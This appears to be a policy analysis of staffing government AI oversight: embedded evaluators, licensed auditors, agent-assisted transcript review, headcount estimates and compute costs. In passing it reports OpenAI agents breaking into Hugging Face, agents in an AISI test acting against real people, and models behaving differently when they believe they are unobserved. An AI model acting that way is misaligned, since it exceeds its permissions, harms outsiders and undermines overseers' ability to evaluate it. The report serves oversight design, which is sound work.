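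Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they could learn what they needed about a textile plant in a day. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and they need time to understand each developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested keeping auditors in place for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. An auditor could be assigned to an AI developer for a fixed term of several years that the developer couldn't cut short, though a longer term would also give them more time to become friendly.

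## Auditors, embedded evaluators and AI agents in place of government staff

A government can get more oversight without hiring more evaluators if private organizations or AI systems do some of the work. Evaluators stationed inside an AI company can inspect its conduct, private auditors can run tests and review the company's evidence, and AI agents can do some of the work in each of these jobs. None of them can fine a developer or restrict a model, so the government would still need its own staff to enforce rules. It would also need people who can judge the quality of the outside work.

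### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with ongoing access to its models and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted the evaluators to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

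Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's contribution but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy, because the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also mentions an open letter from evaluators who oppose such ties.

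METR has a more independent position. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their findings but can't veto them, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

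METR takes no money from AI companies, and its donors include the UK's AISI, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The British government may therefore be helping to fund an inspection that its own staff have no power to carry out.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

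| Evaluator | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR (six people) | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Models' abilities, safeguards, and whether models behave as intended |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
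| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Only METR's team at Anthropic seems to have access close to an employee's. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and in October Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage.

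OpenAI's assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models if their project requires them. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

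In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The limits on conversation are probably the most serious shortfall, because an employee who disagreed with a decision to skip a safety check may be the only person likely to mention it.

Employees also have to feel safe talking. In October, OpenAI fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Fear of speaking was also a problem among the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

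Embedded evaluators can replace some of the staff a government would need to inspect a company's conduct, but they come from the same small pool of experts. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so its team at Anthropic is at least 12% of its staff. Teams of six at all five frontier developers would take 30 people. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

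The government would still have to act on what the evaluators found. METR could publish a report if it discovered that a developer was ignoring its own safety policy, but no American official would have to read the report. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal AI legislation. Such a law would be more useful if it also required the evaluators to report serious violations to the government, including details too sensitive to publish. An agency with even a few technical staff could then decide whether to investigate.

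### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already shown that a few outsiders can learn a lot. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a contractor investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI provided a more complete set only on the last visit. If all three people from METR attended every day, they spent a total of 18 working days on site, not counting Redwood's staff or time spent writing the report.

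A larger team with only the original two days would have worked from incomplete transcripts. The investigators needed enough skill to notice that something was missing and enough time to go back for it. An official investigator with legal powers might have got the complete transcripts sooner.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but they stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received. They acknowledged that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced what they wrote and removed. A government investigator who didn't need an invitation would have less reason to worry about this.

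The report reached people who could act on it. When Amodei argued for slowing AI development, he cited the incident as one of his two main reasons and linked to METR's account of the agents' behavior. So a small team can influence the industry, at least when its subject is already in the news.

Because everyone knew something had gone wrong, the investigators could concentrate on one event and the records connected to it, an advantage that routine oversight lacks. If they had spent the same six days looking for unreported incidents across the company, they might have found nothing and learned little from that.

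### Private auditors

A third-party auditor is a private organization that checks whether a company meets a standard. It can replace government staff who run tests or review a developer's evidence, but someone still has to write the standard and make sure the auditor applies it honestly. An auditor may visit only occasionally, whereas an embedded evaluator stays at the company.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary, and the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House group implementing the accord may let the industry set up its own safety standards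 body. The companies would then have a large say in the standard and also choose who checks them against it.

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California's governor has signed one bill that sets up a framework for these organizations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Under their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, CAISSI would license the auditors.

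| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who supervises the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No public body |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | Possibly an industry body |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Presumably the developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | CAISSI |

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills, and OpenAI told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that it liked the part about verification organizations. The companies may want credible outside checks, or may prefer a private auditor to a government agency that could block a release, so their support is weak evidence about whether the audits would be strict.

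A license alone wouldn't make auditors independent. The auditors in Gujarat were certified, but they worked for the plants they were checking. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, worries that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue would start "rubber-stamping" results without government oversight. To prevent this, the agency could assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. That would require a few administrators, but probably no additional machine learning engineers.

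Private auditors can be as short of time as government evaluators. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess the biology capabilities of GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four and had to narrow its work to fit. A standard that several evaluation organizations have adopted recommends at least 20 business days for many assessments. Replacing government evaluators with private ones doesn't help much if the developer can still set the schedule, so an audit law would need to set a minimum assessment period.

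The supervising agency can be much smaller than the auditors it supervises. Suppose private auditors carry out 50 assessments a year, each of which takes five people four weeks. That is 1,000 person-weeks, or about 22 full-time people at 46 weeks a year. The agency would need four or five people to repeat a random fifth of the assessments, plus others to handle licenses and complaints.

These few government evaluators would need to be at least as skilled as the auditors. If they repeated an assessment and missed the same danger the auditors had missed, their agreement would make a bad audit look sound. Private auditing therefore lowers the number of government evaluators without lowering the expertise they need.

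The agency would also need experts to decide what a good audit looks like. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran 10 promised tests, but someone has to judge whether they were the right tests, and the answer may change with each new model. Leaving that judgment to auditors would be risky because they could save money by choosing an easier standard.

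Even an excellent audit might change nothing under the Great American AI Act, which would require a developer to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a review of Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz doubted that audits would have any force. He also claimed that Anthropic had written one safety document to satisfy a California law but used a different one in practice. If he is right, an auditor who checked only the legal document could approve the company without looking at the policy that guides its decisions.

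The draft act would authorize $100 million for CAISSI, 10 times its current appropriation. The act's sponsors evidently thought the government would need more than a tiny staff even with private auditors.

### AI agents on both sides

Comparisons of human staff leave out the growing share of AI companies' work that AI systems do. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. The same systems can help with safety research, for example by writing tests or reading a model's answers.

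Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 50 safety researchers and CAISI has 30 staff. Each person directs 10 agents, and each agent does a fifth as much useful work as a person, so someone with 10 agents does the work of three people. The developer's staff then do the work of 150 people and CAISI's do the work of 90, so the gap grows from 20 people's work to 60 while both headcounts stay the same.

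| Agents per person | Developer's labor, in people | CAISSI's labor, in people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on either side | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 10 at the developer, none at CAISSI | 150 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 on both sides | 150 | 90 | 1.7 |
| 50 at the developer, 10 at CAISSI | 550 | 90 | 6.1 |

In the last row, CAISSI could return to a ratio of 1.7 either by hiring about 80 more people with 10 agents each or by giving its existing staff 50 agents each. The developer could probably add agents more easily because it owns the models and much of the computing power, while CAISSI would have to pay for both out of a small budget.

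Agents also give evaluators more to examine. They make decisions, write code and leave long records, and a company can start a thousand of them without hiring anyone.

Evaluators could use agents to read those records. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts show a model doing something dangerous. A person who takes 10 minutes over each transcript would need about 1,670 hours to read them all, close to a year of full-time work. If an agent read them first and flagged 90% of the dangerous transcripts and 2% of the harmless ones, the person would have 288 to read (90 + 198), which would take 48 hours.

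The agent would still miss 10 dangerous transcripts. If the evaluator checked 500 of the unflagged ones at random, the chance of finding any of those 10 would be only about 41%. A better precaution would be to hide some transcripts with known problems among the others and see how many the agent catches. This takes skill, because the planted problems have to be as hard to spot as the real ones.

Automated reading replaces a lot of junior labor but little of the judgment of senior evaluators. They would still have to decide which dangers to look for, what a strange result means, and whether it is serious enough to take to a minister. They also have to supervise their own agents. AISI had to pause some of its tests in August after agents in an evaluation acted against real people.

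An agency that uses agents well might therefore need a different mix of people. A team of 30 experienced evaluators with plenty of computing power could outperform 60 evaluators with few agents and many beginners among them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the result would depend on how reliable the agents are at each task.

### Borrowing the developers' models

The best agents run on models from the companies that evaluators are supposed to check. If an evaluator uses a developer's model to examine that same model, the examiner may have the same blind spots as the model it examines. In the earlier calculation, adding a second checker whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's raised the share of hazards found from 80% to 96%. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes, the share stays at 80%, however many copies the evaluator runs.

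A model might also recognize the task and change its behavior. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models think nobody is watching. His warning is about models being tested, but it also gives evaluators a reason to be careful about trusting similar models as testers.

Evaluators could reduce both problems by using models from several companies and comparing the results. They could also run open models on government computers, where no developer could see the tests or cut off access. But open models are several months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, so they might miss an attack that a newer model had invented. Evaluators might sensibly use closed models for the hardest work and open ones as an independent check.

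Governments can also depend on AI companies financially. Britain plans to spend £100 million on a biosecurity lab that will look for biological threats, including any that arise from more powerful AI, and another £65 million on disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye. At the prices the companies charge, the credits could be worth more than the government's £165 million, though providing them probably costs the companies less than their face value.

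The lab has good reasons to accept the offer, since its scientists will presumably get more done with the best models and the companies have no obvious reason to want them to fail. But if the lab one day concluded that an OpenAI or Anthropic model makes it easier to create a pathogen, its managers would have to criticize a company whose credits supported much of their research. METR disclosed a similar concern about its own work. It doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it acknowledged that getting some free use of their products gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

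An evaluator that designed its work around free credits could lose most of its labor in a day if a company withdrew them. The government could limit this dependence by getting the companies to commit the credits for several years, with no right to withdraw them because of the lab's findings. It could also set aside enough money to buy access if a company left. For AISI, which tests the same companies' models directly, paying for the agents from the start would be safer.

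## Estimating how many evaluators are needed

An agency can estimate how many evaluators it needs by listing its tasks and estimating the weeks of labor each one takes. The size of a developer's safety staff affects the estimate only because a company with more staff may release more models. The most detailed public estimate of this kind covers CAISI, and members of Congress and a European think tank have suggested their own figures.

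### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress priced two versions of the American center. A limited center, at $26 million a year, would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write basic standards. An equipped center, at $84 million, would carry out all of the center's own AI-readiness tasks under the AI Action Plan. For example, it would advise intelligence agencies on what to collect about foreign AI projects and help set up a body through which banks and utilities could warn each other of attacks that use AI.

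The Institute for Progress adds 10% for other overheads to the $350,000 a year for each technical employee, which makes $385,000. It then adds 10% of that sum for contractors and grants and 8% for computing, for a total of about $454,000 per employee. At that rate, $26 million pays for 57 people and $84 million for 185.

The costs of the four areas of work give a slightly lower figure for the equipped center:

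| Work of the equipped center | Cost a year | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 (after rounding) |

With one support employee for every six to 10 technical ones, the center would also need 15 to 25 support staff, bringing the total to 164 to 174 people. That is 11 to 21 fewer than the total budget implies. The difference may come from leadership posts or program costs that the ratio doesn't include. A range of 165 to 185 is close enough for most purposes.

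Nearly twice as many people would develop tests and standards as would run tests and monitor the field. If models outgrow the tests as quickly as some testers say, the test developers won't be free to run tests later, and the center will have to hire more people to test more models.

The choice of tasks has the largest effect on the total. The equipped center has more than three times the staff of the limited one, at the same cost per person. Pay also affects the total, because overheads, contractors and computing are all percentages of payroll. If each employee cost 10% more, the equipped center would cost $8.4 million more. The Institute for Progress used one salary for everybody, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

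Several assumptions keep the estimate down. Other agencies would help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and industry would continue to do most of the testing of general abilities. The Institute for Progress left much of the research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack to people outside government, although it thought the center could put many more staff to good use on these problems. The center could therefore usefully spend more than $84 million.

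### Figures from Congress and Europe

The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI, close to the cost of the limited center. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed officials in spring 2026. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize less, $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) was still a committee draft in mid-November.

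The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives the center a lot to do for $20 million. The center would evaluate American and foreign systems, help companies secure their models, support work on standards, and compare American AI with that of rival countries. It would have no power to regulate. It could offer up to 15 technical experts special pay, as high as the vice president's salary. If the center had four testing teams, that would be about four such experts per team.

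When the committee approved the bill in June, it expanded the center's work without raising its budget. According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew one amendment to raise the budget to $100 million and another to remove the limit of 15 experts. He called $20 million "insufficient" but admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

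A month later, just after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. Neither account of his remarks breaks the figure down by task, so it is best read as an informed guess. His draft Great American AI Act would authorize that amount each year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. The money would have to cover more work, because the center would also license the auditors of every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

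For Europe, Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's figure of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. That is more than double the number now in the AI Office's safety and compliance units.

| Proposal | Money a year | Staff | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 | Voluntary testing, support for standards, comparisons with other countries |
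| Limited center | $26 million | 57 | Core tests and basic standards |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 | Rapid testing, Chinese models, tracking of AI progress |
| Pour Demain | – | At least 160 | Supervision of general-purpose models, including enforcement |
| Equipped center | $84 million | 185 | Every Action Plan task related to AI readiness |
| Obernolte | About $100 million | 220 | The duties in H.R. 9363, with no breakdown |

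The American staff numbers all assume $454,000 per person, so they show how many people the money could fund rather than how many anyone has promised to hire. Pour Demain's figure looks low compared with the equipped center's, given that the AI Office, unlike CAISI, needs lawyers and case officers to impose fines. But the EU's code makes developers do much of the testing, and the AI Office has no duty to study foreign competition.

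### A worked estimate

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how many models the staff could test. A simple calculation can provide one, though its inputs are assumptions.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, list 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026, or between five and six per company a year. Some were variants of each other, so four major releases a year from each of five developers seems reasonable. Suppose that:

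- Evaluators test all 20 releases in four risk areas: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards, and loss of control.
- Each area takes four people four weeks, or 16 person-weeks. Four weeks is about the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate.
- Four people in each area spend the whole year building new tests.
- Four more people are a reserve for incidents.
- Everyone works 46 weeks a year.

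Testing then takes 1,280 person-weeks a year (20 × 4 × 16), which is 28 people. With 16 test builders and the reserve of four, the agency needs 48 technical staff. Adding one support employee for every eight technical staff brings the total to 54, which costs about $25 million at the rate used above. H.R. 9363 would not quite cover this cost, even if the center did nothing else.

A team large enough for the average workload over a year can still be too small in busy weeks, which matters because developers in Britain and the United States don't have to wait for evaluators. Each release occupies 16 people for four weeks. With 20 releases a year, an average of about 1.5 are under test at once (20 × 4 ÷ 52). If release dates are random, more than two releases will overlap about 20% of the time, and more than three about 7% of the time. A team of 48 can handle three at once if the test builders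 and the incident reserve stop their other work.

If the agency accepts being overwhelmed at most 10% of the time, it needs enough people for the year's work or for the busy weeks, whichever requires more.

| Situation | Staff for the year's work | Staff for busy weeks | Technical staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 48 | 3 releases × 16 = 48 | 48 |
| Releases double to 40 a year | 76 | 5 releases × 16 = 80 | 80 |
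| Testing window halves to two weeks | 48 | 2 releases × 32 = 64 | 64 |
| Both changes | 76 | 3 releases × 32 = 96 | 96 |
| Both changes, plus inspection of internal models | 106 | 96 + 30 = 126 | 126 |

Doubling the number of releases increases the staff needed by only two-thirds, because the same test builders and incident reserve can serve any number of releases. Halving the testing window increases the staff needed by a third, because twice as many people have to work on each release at once, even though the total work for the year stays the same.

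That assumes eight people can do in two weeks what four can do in four. Often they can't, especially if they share one capped connection to the model or have to wait for one result before planning the next test. The short window would then make the tests worse, and no amount of hiring would fully make up for it.

The last row assumes six inspectors, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, at each of five developers. They would follow models their assigned developer uses internally, so they couldn't leave whenever another company released something. If the government relied on embedded evaluators for this, it would need only a few people to act on their reports. With all 30 inspectors and support staff, the agency would have 142 people and cost about $64 million. Obernolte's $100 million would cover that and leave about $36 million for standards, foreign models and extra computing.

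Release dates probably aren't random. Of the 12 models that McFadyen and colleagues list, four came out in November and December 2025 and none in June or July. If companies time their releases in response to each other, the busy weeks will be busier than calculated.

The most uncertain assumption is how much work each test takes. Stein and colleagues thought some threats might need a dozen auditors. If every area needed 12 people instead of four, the starting case would require 144 technical staff, more than all three workload changes together would require. But if half the tests could stop after one person had spent two weeks on automated checks, about 36 would be enough. AISI and CAISI could narrow this range with little effort by recording how many hours staff spend on each test and publishing the averages.

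The saving from automated checks depends on whether they can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. If they can't, the agency will assign its experts to the wrong models.

### Computing or another hire

A test that gives a model too few tokens can make it look much weaker than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, examined how AI agents perform when they can use more tokens on each task. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With a limit of 50 million, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours.

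The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in these task lengths was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An agency that always used the lower limit would underestimate the latest model's abilities and expect a more dangerous model later than it should.

Low token limits are misleading because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. The estimate is based only on hacking and software tasks, and the variation around it is large. Still, no model AISI tested could complete its 20-hour simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

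Raising the limit to 50 million tokens is cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the testing company Irregular, the average attempt at that limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI has a set of 71 short hacking tasks and normally runs each one five times. At $10 an attempt, that is $3,550 per model, or $71,000 for 20 releases a year, which is about a fifth of the cost of one technical employee.

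Testing models on tasks that would take a person a week could cost more than either center's whole computing budget, which would be about $5.7 million for the equipped center and about $1.8 million for the limited one. At the rate of the most expensive attempts, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200. Running 71 such tasks five times each, with a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $426,000 per model and $8.5 million for 20 releases. The set of 71 week-long tasks is hypothetical, and the price of tokens may fall, but tests of this length already exist. AISI mentions one by the research group Epoch in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software.

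The $8.5 million could instead pay for about 24 technical staff. But an agency could run the longest tests on only the five releases a year that seem most likely to set a new record, which would cost $2.1 million, or about as much as six hires. Those six people could do a lot of useful work, but they couldn't find out what a model does after 500 million tokens if the agency had money for only 50 million.

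More computing doesn't always help. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limits on several public tests beyond their usual levels:

| Test | Change in token limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
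| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems. In its briefing, AISI reported a much larger improvement on software tasks, about 25%, but that comparison started from 1 million tokens, which is less than many published tests allow. The gain an agency can expect therefore depends as much on its starting token budget as on how many tokens it adds.

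Feedback also affects how much the extra tokens achieve. When models could submit several answers to each question on Humanity's Last Exam, their scores rose by 25 points if researchers told them whether each answer was right, and by nine points without that feedback. A hacker usually learns quickly whether an attack has worked, while someone trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks to find out. Extra computing will therefore probably reveal more in cybersecurity than in biology, where an agency might do better to spend the money on another specialist.

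Evaluators also have to decide when to stop paying for more tokens. If a model's score is still rising at the token limit, the test shows only a lower bound on its ability. If the score has leveled off, more tokens are a waste. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop to help evaluators spend computing where it is most useful, and it is developing ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. That work takes skilled people, so an agency can't replace its whole staff with a larger computing budget.

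If the computing budget is set at 8% of payroll and overheads, an agency with few staff can also afford few long tests. For a center of 30 people, 8% is about $920,000 a year, enough to run the hypothetical week-long hacking tasks on two models and almost nothing else. If such a center received another $426,000, it would probably learn more by testing a third model than by hiring a 31st employee, as long as someone already on staff could design the tasks and interpret the results.
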